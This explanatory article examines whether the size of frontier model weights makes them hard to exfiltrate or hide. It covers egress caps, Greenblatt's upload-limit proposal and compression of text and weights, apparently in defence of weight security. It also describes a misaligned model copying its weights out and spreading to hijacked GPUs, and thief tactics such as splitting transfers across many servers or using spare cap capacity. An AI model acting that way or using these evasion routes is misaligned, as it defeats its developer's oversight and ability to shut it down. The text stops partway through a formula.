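# Do the size of model weights and the hardware they need make an AI model hard to hide or back up?

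## How large a model is, and why its size is thought to make it hard to hide

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, is mostly a very long list of numbers. Each number is called a parameter, and together they are the model's weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and the developer then saves them as files. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot switch that copy off.

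A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, takes up between hundreds of gigabytes and several terabytes, and the hardware needed to run it is expensive. Some security experts conclude that nobody could easily move such a model out of its developer's systems and keep it hidden, and that the model could not do this by itself either. Others expect compression, smaller models and rented or hijacked computers to gradually remove these obstacles. Taking weights out of the developer's systems without permission is usually called exfiltration, whether a person or the model does it.

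Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. The software splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions that use the weights. This gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Because each new token requires the weights, they have to be kept in memory that the processor can read very quickly, which is why running a model takes so much more equipment than storing it.

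### From parameters to gigabytes

The size of the file follows from two numbers:

file size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. Companies that serve models to users often reduce this to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantization. It shrinks the file but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

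GLM-5.2, for example, is a very large model whose weights anyone may download. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai, lists it in *GLM-5* at 744 billion parameters and 16 bits per parameter, so the file should be 744 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 1,488 billion bytes, or about 1.49 terabytes (TB). At 4 bits per parameter, it is 372 gigabytes (GB). Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller open-weight model from Alibaba, has 27 billion parameters and needs 54 GB at 16 bits. At 4 bits it needs 13.5 GB, which fits on a cheap USB stick.

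| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 244 GB | 122 GB | 61 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 1.49 TB | 744 GB | 372 GB |
| A hypothetical larger model | 3 trillion | 6 TB | 3 TB | 1.5 TB |

Real file sizes differ slightly from the formula's estimates. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* reports 753,329,940,480 parameters in the published files, against Z.ai's headline figure of 744 billion, which raises the 16-bit size to 1.51 TB. The 4-bit estimate is further off. One 4-bit version, which the hosting company FriendliAI lists in *GLM 5.2 NVFP4*, takes about 410 GB, partly because its maker left the attention layers (the parts that relate tokens to one another) at 16 bits. Another volunteer, lukealonso, quantized only the model's "expert" layers in *GLM-5.2-NVFP4*. A "4-bit model"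 is usually only mostly at 4 bits, and the formula is accurate to within about ten percent.

Most developers of closed models don't publish parameter counts, so the formula can't be applied to those models directly. The best first-hand evidence of their size is in the *Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in February. Among its security controls, the company lists limits on outgoing data, meant to slow down and expose any attempt to remove "multi-terabyte model weights". That phrase indicates the size of the file but leaves the parameter count uncertain, because it doesn't specify a model or a precision. Two terabytes could hold one trillion parameters at 16 bits each, two trillion at 8 bits, or four trillion at 4 bits.

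Outside estimates are similar. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell, Henniger and colleagues (2026) use a figure of 1 TB for a frontier model, which they say is rough. A reader who replied to them cited Elon Musk's figures of 3 trillion parameters for Grok-3 and Grok-4 and 6 trillion for Grok-5. At 4 to 8 bits per parameter, those come to 1.5 to 3 TB and 3 to 6 TB. Musk's figures are second-hand here, but the reader's overall range of 1 to 10 TB for a frontier model fits Anthropic's wording and is probably as good as public evidence allows.

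### Disk, working memory and idle parameters

A model of 1.5 terabytes fits on a consumer hard drive, which can hold several times as much. But running it at a useful speed normally requires GPUs, chips built to do many calculations at once, and the weights have to fit in the memory attached to them. FriendliAI's listing gives the memory of its data-centre GPUs as 80 to 192 GB each, so none of them can hold GLM-5.2 on its own, even at 4 bits.

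Weights too large for one GPU are usually split among several in one server. By FriendliAI's figures, the 410 GB version takes up about 55 GB on each of eight cards, so it fits on eight 80 GB cards. Split among four, it would take up about 110 GB on each, more than an 80 GB card can hold. The software also needs memory for a record of the text it has processed so far, which grows with the length of the exchange. The weights of the 16-bit version alone would fill nineteen 80 GB cards. Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, ran a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, on a single A100, an older data-centre card.

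GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Of its 78 layers, 75 each contain 256 separate blocks, called "experts", and the model selects eight of them for each token, plus one that is always used. As a result, only about 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters, roughly five percent, are active at a time. Similarly, the name Qwen3.5-122B-A10B indicates that the model has 122 billion parameters in total, of which 10 billion are active.

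A thief could not get by with only the 40 billion active parameters, because the selection changes from token to token and from layer to layer. Such a model is fast for its size because each token requires arithmetic with only the active parameters. But the file size and the memory needed depend on the total number of parameters, so the model is just as bulky to move or store as any other of that size.

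### Dormant copies, running copies and the people who might make them

The gap between disk and GPU memory separates dormant copies of a model from running ones, though people tend to call both a "hidden copy". A dormant copy is a set of weights in storage. It needs only a disk and does nothing until somebody loads it. A running copy is loaded on hardware and produces output, so it needs GPUs, electricity, usually a network connection, and someone who pays for all of these, knowingly or not. An ordinary backup is a dormant copy that its owner hopes to run one day.

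It also matters who makes the copy, and the case that gets the most attention is the model copying itself. In its risk report, Anthropic treats this as one of eight routes from a misbehaving model to serious harm. In this scenario, Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, copies weights to an outside server, sets itself up to run there, and earns or steals the means to get more computing power. Anthropic expected the first steps to be few and highly suspicious, and running for long afterwards to be near or beyond the model's abilities. It trusted monitoring, and the lack of any sign that the model had such goals, more than the protections around the weights, which it rated only a weak mitigating factor on this route. It also noted that a failed escape could still do damage, because if the model copied its weights to a badly secured server and then ran out of money, other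 people could steal them from there.

The second candidate is an outside thief, and thieves vary widely in resources. Anthropic says it designs its stronger tier of protection to stop most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It does not design that tier to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, or about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

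Insiders already have legitimate access. Anthropic also leaves "sophisticated insiders" out of scope, defining them as people who have standing access to the systems that process weights or can request it for a limited time. People who aren't employees can have access too. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked after the company gave researchers the weights. That case is relevant to the discussion of weight security in AXRP's episode *30* (2024), a podcast interview with the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish.

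A model, a state and an insider start from very different positions, so an argument that applies to one may well not apply to the other two. A model owns no hardware and can act only through its software and network connections, in an environment that its developer monitors. A state has its own data centres and could run a stolen model without hijacking anyone else's hardware. An insider may be able to get physical access to a drive.

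### O'Reilly and Ladish

Palisade showed that AI models, when instructed to, could hack deliberately vulnerable machines and copy open weights onto them. In May 2026, the security consultant Jamieson O'Reilly told The Guardian, as reported by Futurism, that the size of the weights would make such copying hard to hide. Skilled intruders try to be quiet, and he pointed to "how much noise it would make to send 100GB through an enterprise network" for each newly hacked host. He thought the experiment was probably the first of its kind, but said that malware has copied itself between machines for decades and that a company with even moderate monitoring would be a much harder target than the test network.

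O'Reilly's figure of 100 GB was realistic for that experiment. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an AI specialist who put the copied file at about 119 GB, roughly what the formula gives for the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model at 8 bits. GLM-5.2 as published is more than twelve times that size, so copying a frontier model should make far more noise. But O'Reilly was talking about a worm, a program that spreads from host to host and has to transfer the file each time, whereas a single backup needs only one transfer.

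Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science he thought that anything as powerful as Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself for the time being because of the resources it would need, especially hardware. Mythos is an Anthropic model that the company was then withholding from the public.

Ladish, who directs Palisade and used to work on Anthropic's security team, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He told The Guardian that the world was fast approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, since it could "self-exfiltrate its weights and copy itself to thousands of computers around the world". He was more careful in a longer discussion on *All Compute Is Food*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast from the same month. There he called it "a significant limitation" that most computers a hacker might break into have no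 GPU that could run a capable model. But he sees this as a search problem, and not necessarily a very hard one, because there are millions of suitable GPUs among the world's billions of computers. He said that stopping copies running on a million machines might mean shutting down the internet, which he thought terrifying though perhaps possible.

He also conceded, in a remark the newspaper quotation leaves out, that it would be significantly harder for a model inside an AI company to reach its own weights and send them to an outside server than it was for Mythos to break out of its container and send an email in a test. He doubted that models could do this yet. So the two men were closer on how hard it is for a model to copy itself out than their quotations suggest. They differ mostly over what happens once a capable model has escaped.

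### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case from size looks like this:

1. Leaving: moving the weights out is slow or conspicuous.
2. Keeping: someone would find the stored file.
3. Running: the hardware that can run the model is scarce and traceable.
4. Substitution: nothing smaller would serve.

Therefore it is hard to keep a covert backup of a frontier model, or to hide one across many machines.

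The UK's AI Security Institute divides the task similarly in its RepliBench evaluation, which tests separate capabilities, including extracting weights from a controlled environment, deploying to new systems, and acquiring money or computing power.

Leaving, Keeping and Running are separate obstacles, and a defender may need only one of them to hold. For example, if a copy never gets out, nobody has to search for it. But not every obstacle applies to every copy. A dormant backup uses no GPUs, so Running doesn't apply to it, and the claim that covert backups are hard can depend only on Leaving and Keeping.

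For Leaving to hold, the file must be large compared with what normally flows out of the same systems. A hundred gigabytes may stand out on an office network but go unnoticed in the traffic of a company that serves hundreds of millions of users. The defender must also watch every exit, including those outside the network, since a drive carried out in a bag makes none of the noise O'Reilly describes. The defender must then respond to the alarm in time. Rinberg and colleagues write that a thief who takes more data is more likely to get caught, but they add an exception for a thief who can take the whole model in one operation, who need not care about getting caught afterwards.

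To find a hidden model, a searcher needs a reason to look and the right to look where the file is stored. They must be able to recognise the file even if someone has renamed it, encrypted it or cut it into pieces. They must also find every copy, because one is enough to make more. In an essay excerpted in *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argued that exfiltration is probably impossible to reverse, because copies and backups are so easy to make and so hard to track down completely.

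The argument that running a hidden copy would expose it depends on suitable GPUs being scarce and on their owners checking what runs on them. If GPUs are scarce but owners don't check, a copy can keep running unnoticed. If owners check carefully but there are millions of them in dozens of countries, the copy has many chances to find a careless one. The argument also assumes that whoever holds the weights must borrow, rent or steal the hardware, which is true of a model and of most criminals but not of a state. Detection is uncertain even within a single company. Anthropic notes that many of its staff could spot unwanted use of its chips, because the chips are so valuable, but still rates this as a weak safeguard against a model that secretly launches a copy of itself on the company's own systems.

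Whether another model can serve as a substitute depends on what the copy is for. A rival company that wants a frontier model's lead over free ones must take that model. A criminal who wants help with break-ins might be content with a model that anyone can download. Someone who wants to preserve a particular model can't replace it with a different one, although a compressed version of the same model might do. For self-spreading malware, the premise that a model's size makes it hard to hide had some support in the autumn of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reported that, in Anthropic's experiments, the models able to spread reliably were too large for cheap household devices, while the models that fitted on such devices could not do the whole job unaided. It added that not every hacked machine would have to hold a model.

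The other three premises depend on the size of the file, so they are much weaker wherever Substitution fails. Someone who will settle for Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits has a 13.5 GB file to move, store and run, about an eighth of the size O'Reilly had in mind.

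## Moving the weights out: transfer time and limits on outgoing data

The first premise, "Leaving", is that moving weights out of a developer's systems is slow or conspicuous. Size alone doesn't make it slow. A connection of 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), which many offices have, carries 125 megabytes a second, so the 1.49 TB of GLM-5.2 would take about 3.3 hours. The 100 GB that O'Reilly had in mind would take 13 minutes. Real transfers rarely reach a link's full speed, but even at half speed a thief who started in the evening could finish before morning. Data centres also have much faster links.

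Moving the weights out becomes slow when the developer caps how much data can leave a group of servers in a given time. Security engineers call this cap an egress limit.

| Weights | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s | Under a cap of 100 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits (13.5 GB) | 2 minutes | 11 seconds | 3 hours |
| GLM-5.2 at 4 bits (372 GB) | 50 minutes | 5 minutes | 3.7 days |
| GLM-5.2 at 16 bits (1.49 TB) | 3.3 hours | 20 minutes | 15 days |
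| A hypothetical 6 TB model | 13 hours | 80 minutes | 60 days |

The last column assumes that the thief gets the whole allowance. More generally:

days needed = size of the weights ÷ (daily cap × share of the cap the thief can use)

The cap has to apply to the total data leaving all servers, not just to each server. In a comment under *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Roy Rinberg describes a thief who breaks into 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For GLM-5.2, that is 149 MB per server, a transfer few people would notice.

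A developer that serves customers can't set the cap on outgoing data near zero, because its answers to them leave by the same route that stolen weights would. How well the cap protects the weights therefore depends on how large they are compared with the data that has to go out each day. A cap can delay the theft of a 1.5 TB model for months if the model sends its users 10 GB of text a day, but only for a few hours if it sends them 10 TB a day.

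### Greenblatt's proposal

Ryan Greenblatt proposed a defence based on this ratio in February 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He meant it to work against both human thieves and misaligned models, since a cap on outgoing bytes applies to any sender.

He first estimated how much text a developer's best model processes over its working life. He reasoned that a developer expecting to use a model far more than it trained it would do better to spend more on training a better one. He therefore expected the model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, and possibly fewer than in training. Under the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, a rule of thumb for getting the most capability from a training budget, developers train on about 20 tokens per parameter. He inferred from this that the number of tokens processed in use might be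 roughly similar to the number of parameters.

That reading is generous, because most of the tokens a model processes are ones it reads, such as documents and code that users paste in, and those never have to leave the data centre. It does give 200 to 2,000 tokens per parameter (20 times 10 or 100), and Greenblatt did allow for output a few orders of magnitude larger than the model.

He ran the numbers for GPT-6, then a hypothetical model two generations after GPT-4. He assumed that GPT-4 was about 1 TB compressed and that each generation would have ten times as many parameters, which put GPT-6 at 100 TB, or 1e14 bytes. For the output, he imagined GPT-6 writing a short, 100,000-token book for every person on earth, about 8e14 tokens in all. As a check, he took Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI generated around 100 billion words a day, guessed that a tenth came from GPT-4, and multiplied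 by ten for each generation, which gave 2e14 tokens in six months.

The 8e14 tokens in the books could take up more or less space than the 1e14 bytes of weights, depending on how tightly the text is compressed. As plain text, at roughly 2 bytes per token, the books would fill 1,600 TB, sixteen times the size of the weights. At 1 bit per token, they would fill 100 TB, the same as the weights. At 0.1 bits per token, which Greenblatt called optimistic, they would fill 10 TB, so a thief who used every outgoing bit would get only a tenth of the weights.

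To pack the text this tightly, he proposed two data centres and two models:

1. The outer data centre receives a user's question, gives it an ID and passes it inwards, with a random seed that settles any chance choices in the answer.
2. The inner data centre, the only place that holds the strong model's weights, generates the answer.
3. It compresses the answer using a weak model and sends out only the compressed answer and the ID.
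4. The outer data centre has a copy of the same weak model, which it uses to restore the answer for the user.

The weak model has to be one whose theft the developer could accept. Greenblatt suggested using GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 to protect GPT-5. The developer would train the weak model to imitate the strong one, and ideally also train the strong one to write answers that the weak one can easily predict.

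He also suggested other ways to reduce outgoing traffic. If the model drafts several answers and picks the best, only that one has to leave the data centre. Researchers who use the model heavily could work on machines next to the inner data centre, behind a separate limit on outgoing data. The developer could also regularly shuffle the order of the model's neurons. This doesn't change what the model does, but pieces stolen on different days would no longer fit together unless the thief undid the shuffling. He wanted several independent meters on the outgoing cables, and ideally hardware that physically could not carry the weights out quickly.

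Fabien Roger ran a small experiment for the Redwood Research post to test how far the compression could go. He fine-tuned a larger model to answer questions, trained a smaller one to imitate it, and measured how well the smaller one predicted the larger one's answers. He got below 1 bit per token, but reaching 0.1 bits looked unlikely without further measures. That much compression would bring the GPT-6 example to about break-even.

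Greenblatt estimated a 25 percent chance, roughly, that the scheme would be a cheap way to ensure that attackers could not extract the weights without getting past the data centre's physical security. He gave about a 60 percent chance that compression and upload limits would be a useful defence even without a strong guarantee. By his own account, he was not a security expert, and no expert had reviewed the post.

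His figure for the weights now looks too high. Frontier models in early 2026 probably took up 1 to 10 TB, at most a tenth of what he assumed for GPT-6. He had knowingly left out gains in efficiency, which let developers get more capability from fewer parameters. He later wrote that the strategy looked somewhat less compelling because developers, particularly OpenAI, had turned towards smaller models. He guessed, with very low confidence, from the speed of OpenAI's o1-mini that it had about 100 billion parameters, which take up only 100 GB at 8 bits each. He thought this weakened the strategy only to a limited extent, because models of that kind do much of their work in long reasoning that users typically don't need to see and that therefore doesn't have to be sent out.

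### Compressing the text so that the cap can be tighter

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such compression can go with current models. Two of the five authors, Nicholas Carlini and Keri Warr, work at Anthropic.

Their lossless method, which restores the text exactly, is arithmetic coding. The sender and the receiver have the same language model, which gives a probability for every possible next token. The sender divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible token, with a length equal to that token's probability. It moves to the segment of the token that actually comes next, divides that segment in the same way using the model's next prediction, and repeats this until the end of the text. Any number inside the final segment identifies the whole text, so the sender transmits one such number. The receiver makes the same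 divisions with its own copy of the model and uses the number to recover the tokens.

More predictable text leaves a wider final segment, which takes fewer digits to pinpoint. A token to which the model assigns probability *p* takes −log₂(*p*) bits to encode. That is about 0.15 bits for a probability of 90 percent and about 10 bits for a probability of one in a thousand.

The researchers tried this on a large set of real conversations between users and chatbots, sorted by topic. With Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, they compressed the text to 18 percent of its original size. They then trained ten LoRA adapters, small files of extra weights that each specialised the model in predicting text on one topic. Using the right adapter reduced the compressed size to 9 percent, and using one chosen automatically from the user's prompt alone reduced it to 10 percent. A second set of conversations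 gave similar results. This is about 1.4 bits per token, fourteen times what Greenblatt had hoped for, although the researchers did not train the small model to imitate one particular strong model, as he had suggested.

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives the example of a 1 TB model whose developer sends out 1 TB of text a day. If outgoing data is capped at just that amount, a thief would need one day to steal the weights in the worst case, where the theft uses the entire allowance. Lossless compression lets the developer cut the cap to about a tenth, which raises the time to about 10 days. For mathematics and coding answers, having the model rewrite each answer as briefly as possible before compression roughly doubles the time to 20 days, but the user receives the shorter version.

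The most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. A larger model, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. The machines that run Opus can also run an identical Haiku to generate the same questions, so only the answers, ten bits in total, have to cross the barrier. If this always worked, it would extend worst-case protection to about 250 days.

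The method works on only some problems. Rinberg and colleagues tested it on problems that Haiku had got wrong and a stronger model had got right. After the ten answers, Haiku solved 23 to 72 percent of these problems on the easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones. The 72 percent figure comes from only 12 problems. Opus could also consult the correct solution while answering, which it could not do in ordinary use.

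A control experiment casts more doubt on how much the ten bits contribute. When Haiku answered its own questions, it did nearly as well on most of the tests as it did with Opus's answers. On programming problems it fixed 36 percent by itself and 38 percent with Opus's answers. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very hard set of expert questions, the figures were 6.5 and 7.9 percent, and on competition mathematics Haiku did slightly better alone. Much of the improvement seems to come from Haiku taking a second, more careful look at the problem. When Opus also wrote the questions, the programming figure rose to 52 percent, so better questions would probably help, but in practice the small model has to write them.

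The researchers suggest falling back on lossless compression whenever the questions fail, so the 250 days of protection depend heavily on how often that happens. If half of all text needed the fallback, the compressed text would average about 5 percent of its original size, and protection would drop to roughly 21 days. Even if only a tenth of the text needed it, protection would drop to around 80 days.

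All of these methods also need the two copies of the small model to compute exactly the same thing, but different chips and software produce tiny numerical differences. In arithmetic coding, a single mismatch can garble everything after it. Some partial remedies exist, such as restarting the code at intervals so that an error spoils only one block, but the researchers still consider reliable compression across different machines an open problem.

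### How much text goes out, and how much a thief could use

The figure of 1 TB of text a day is a rough guess based on a calculation with an arithmetic error. Rinberg started from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and handled about 1 trillion tokens a day in November 2025. He converted these to 500 GB at 2 bytes per token, but the correct result is 2 TB. He then assumed that about half the tokens were output and that OpenAI produced four times as much as OpenRouter. With the error corrected, the total is 4 TB a day, which cuts the time needed to move the weights out to 6 hours without compression and about two and a half days with it. However, a reader of the post estimated that only about 10 percent of tokens are output. That would lower the total to 0.8 TB a day, so the original guess may be about right.

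The same reader collected other figures from 2025. OpenAI's service for software developers, not counting ChatGPT, handled about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October. Google's volume rose from roughly 500 trillion tokens a month in May to about 1,000 trillion in July. If a tenth of Google's July tokens were output, it produced about 7 TB of text a day, or 700 GB per data centre if it had ten. The reader extrapolated this growth, admittedly naively, to a sixteenfold rise over the next eight months, and estimated that each data centre would output 1 to 10 TB a day in early 2026. Rinberg largely agreed.

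Set against weights of 1 to 10 TB, this gives a very wide range:

| Weights and daily text per site | No compression | Lossless compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 TB of weights, 1 TB of text | 10 days | about 100 days |
| 1 TB of weights, 1 TB of text | 1 day | about 10 days |
| 1 TB of weights, 10 TB of text | 2.4 hours | about 1 day |

A cap on outgoing data protects the weights less as traffic grows, unless the weights grow as fast. Traffic would cancel a tenfold gain from compression after doubling a little more than three times, which would take under seven months at Google's mid-2025 growth rate. Developers can spread the traffic over more data centres, each with its own cap, but a thief who gets into several could take a different part of the weights from each.

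These times assume that the thief uses all the outgoing data the cap allows. Another reader objected that this is unrealistic because someone at OpenAI would surely notice if every request failed for 24 hours. Greenblatt had similarly argued that to use most of the outgoing traffic, a thief would have to fake a huge number of requests over a long period, or hide pieces of the weights in real answers without making the answers noticeably worse (developers can also check outputs for hidden data). Rinberg accepted the point and suggested scaling the numbers accordingly, so a thief who can use only a tenth of the cap would need ten times as long.

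This is a good objection, but its strength depends on how tight the cap is. Traffic rises and falls during the day, so the cap has to leave room for peaks. If it is twice the average traffic, then half of it is spare on average, and a thief could use that half without causing any customer's request to fail. Only somebody watching the total flow could spot the theft. One remedy Rinberg mentions is to allow short bursts but enforce a fixed daily total, which leaves less spare capacity.

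He sees a cap as a way to slow a theft that would otherwise be over before anyone could react, so that it takes days or weeks and monitoring and staff have time to stop it. He does not expect the cap to stop a theft by itself. He likes it mainly because it is simple. A rate limit can be a program of under 200 lines, or just a low-bandwidth cable, and it still works even if the thief controls every computer behind it.

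### Who has adopted caps

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. The controls were part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stronger tier of protection that the company activated with the release of Claude Opus 4. Its security systems can block a connection when unusual outgoing traffic suggests a theft. Anthropic did not publish the limits. It expected them to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed, which implies that they were not that low yet.

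Anthropic's accompanying report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes the cap on outgoing data as experimental, whereas many of the company's other new controls follow established practice. To set any limit, staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why, which helped them detect and respond to intrusions even before the cap was tight. The report also calls the limits a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that becomes necessary.

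Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter version in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of the protections a developer would need against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach that level of protection by 2028 or 2029. The acknowledgements list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI among the contributors, but the draft is a proposal and doesn't show that any company has built such a system.

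In the draft, the weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines that each occupy a single building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, even if nobody detects an attempt to move the weights out. The draft gives no figure for this limit and leaves each organisation to set it based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. According to the draft, the approach works only if the weights are substantially larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave; otherwise, the developer needs other controls.

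The draft makes that condition easier to meet by mainly considering a company whose models do AI research internally, on a network with no outside connection, and so don't send text to millions of customers. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers and summarising results before they leave the enclave.

A hardware cap slows the developer's own transfers as well as a thief's. At 100 GB a day, a company would need about 15 days to send a new 1.49 TB model to another site. The draft therefore requires transfers above the limit to use encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites, because the machines must constantly exchange large amounts of data.

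### What a cap misses

The most obvious gap in limits on outgoing data is that somebody could carry out a drive, since the data on it never crosses the network. Greenblatt proposed a building with thick concrete walls and a single entrance, where guards search and scan everyone who leaves and staff work in groups that watch one another. He admitted that non-metallic storage might still get through and that someone might drill through a wall, but he thought that forcing thieves to attempt a physical theft would be a big win. The need for physical access would rule out most criminals working from abroad, and a model acting alone would need a human accomplice, but it would do much less against an insider or a state.

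Caps on outgoing data also do little to protect small files. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives the example of an organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own premises with a private LoRA adapter. Anyone can download the main model, so a thief needs only the adapter, which is typically 10 to 200 MB. Based on about 20 colleagues, Rinberg estimated that such a team sends out around 5 GB a week. With a cap of 1 GB a day, a 100 MB adapter could be stolen in 2.4 hours. Lossless compression of the team's outgoing text would allow a lower cap, which would stretch that to about a day. Caps are similarly weak protection for the smaller, cheaper models that companies serve in huge volumes, and for the code and research notes behind a frontier model, which are tiny compared with its weights.

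Finally, a thief may not need to take the weights anywhere. Someone who controls the developer's servers could run the model there without the usual monitoring and send out only the answers. Ten thousand pages of text come to a few tens of megabytes, too little for any workable cap on outgoing data to stop. Greenblatt thought this could still cause huge problems, but that it was considerably less bad than losing the weights, since the developer can end it by regaining control of its machines. The cap also wouldn't stop a misaligned model from secretly running a copy of itself on its developer's own chips.

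## How far weights can be compressed, and what is lost

If a daily cap limits outgoing data, a thief who compresses the weights to a tenth of their size needs only a tenth as many days to send them out. How far the weights can be compressed depends on what the recipient needs to do with them.

Lossless compression, like a ZIP file, restores every weight exactly when unpacked. Quantization for serving permanently discards some precision, and the model has to run well and fast in its compressed form because users are waiting for answers. Compression for transfer only has to get the file to its destination, so the model can be slow to unpack and badly damaged, as long as further training can repair it.

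Weights can be compressed further for transfer than for serving, for two reasons. First, a GPU that serves a quantized model has to decode billions of weights for every token, which rules out complicated formats, whereas a thief only has to unpack the file once and can spend days doing it. Second, damage from compression matters less, because a damaged model may still hold most of what it learned, and a little training can bring much of that back. Training a frontier model from nothing is far more expensive.

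### Lossless compression

The usual 16-bit format for weights, BFloat16, gives each number 1 bit for its sign, 8 for its exponent (its rough size) and 7 for its digits. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, measured how much information each part contains. The signs and digits look nearly random, so they hardly compress. Models use only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents, and a few account for most weights, so the exponent contains about 2.6 bits of information. Giving short codes to the common exponents reduces the average to about 11 bits per parameter. This cut Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, from 812 GB to 551 GB without changing its outputs at all.

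Better software can't make lossless compression much more effective. Each 16-bit weight holds about 10.6 bits of information: 1 for the sign, 2.6 for the exponent and 7 for the digits. The file can therefore shrink by a factor of about 1.5 at most. In *ZipServ*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated the same limit from other models, and their own system saves up to 30 percent. Lossless compression would shrink GLM-5.2 from 1.49 TB to about 1 TB.

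Files that are already quantized leave less room for lossless compression. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports reductions of up to ten times, but in crude 4-bit formats, which round most weights to the same few values. Such files compress well because the rounding has already destroyed much of the information. In two widely used formats that round more carefully, the researchers found files only 1.1 to 1.3 times larger than the minimum size for lossless compression. At that rate, a 372 GB 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 would shrink to roughly 290 to 340 GB.

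### Quantization for serving

At 4 bits, each weight takes one of 16 values, which the software multiplies by a scaling factor shared by a group of neighbouring weights. Whether this harms the model depends on how strict the test is. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) uses two standards. Some models needed as little as 3.3 bits per parameter to keep their scores on common tests within normal run-to-run variation. They needed 5 to 6 bits to keep their next-token probabilities so close to the original model's that the two could agree on the next token 99 percent of the time. The paper also cites evidence that popular 4-bit methods can lose 3 to 5 percent on some complex tasks. Unsloth's *GLM-5.2-GGUF* page describes 4-bit and 5-bit versions of that model as "generally lossless", which is safest to read by the looser standard, based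 on test scores.

Compression can also change how a model works without changing its score. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave programming problems to four models that could run their own code and revise it. They found no statistically significant drop in scores at 4 bits, but the best model solved only 14 percent of the problems, so the test could easily have missed a moderate drop. At 16 bits, the smallest model solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after running some. With one 4-bit method, it solved none without running code and 25 after running some.

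Below 4 bits, performance falls on long tasks well before it falls on short ones. Kim (2026), in *NariQ*, compares quantized versions of Qwen3.8-27B on DeepSWE, a set of 113 software engineering tasks that take an agent about 150 tool calls each. One 3-bit version scored 96.9 percent on competition mathematics, against 97.7 for the original, but solved only 63 percent as many DeepSWE tasks. No other published version at or below 3 bits solved more than 72 percent as many as the original. One plausible reason is that small errors add up. An agent that gets each of 150 steps right 99.9 percent of the time has an 86 percent chance of making no errors. At 99.5 percent per step, the chance is 47 percent, though real agents can notice and correct some of their errors.

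Kim's own method largely fixed this at 2.5 and 3 bits. Quantizers tune a compressed model on sample text, and many count errors on every token equally. Kim used records of agents at work and counted only errors on tokens the model had written, ignoring the files and tool outputs it had read. The method also gives more bits to the parts of the model most sensitive to error.

| Qwen3.8-27B | File size | DeepSWE tasks solved, of 113 |
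|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 55.6 GB | 44 |
| 3.0 bits | 10.1 GB | 47 |
| 2.5 bits | 8.4 GB | 46 |
| 2.0 bits | 6.8 GB | 33 |

The differences between the first three rows are within noise. So by late 2026 a good 27-billion-parameter model could shrink about sixfold with no measurable loss on long tasks, but after an eightfold reduction it could no longer do a quarter of them. The 16-bit file also includes the parts that handle images, which the smaller files leave out.

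Heavily quantized models also tend to write more before they answer, which *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) calls token inflation. Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues (2026), in *GSQ*, measured this on a popular 2-bit version of the small model Qwen3-8B. On graduate-level science questions, the 2-bit version used about two thirds more tokens than the original and scored 46 percent instead of 58. A thief who runs such a model has a smaller file to store but needs more computing time.

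Better formats alone probably won't push the limit much lower. Information theory gives the smallest average error that any code can achieve on independent random numbers that follow a bell curve. As a share of the numbers' own variance (their average squared distance from the mean), it is:

smallest possible error = 2^(−2 × bits per number)

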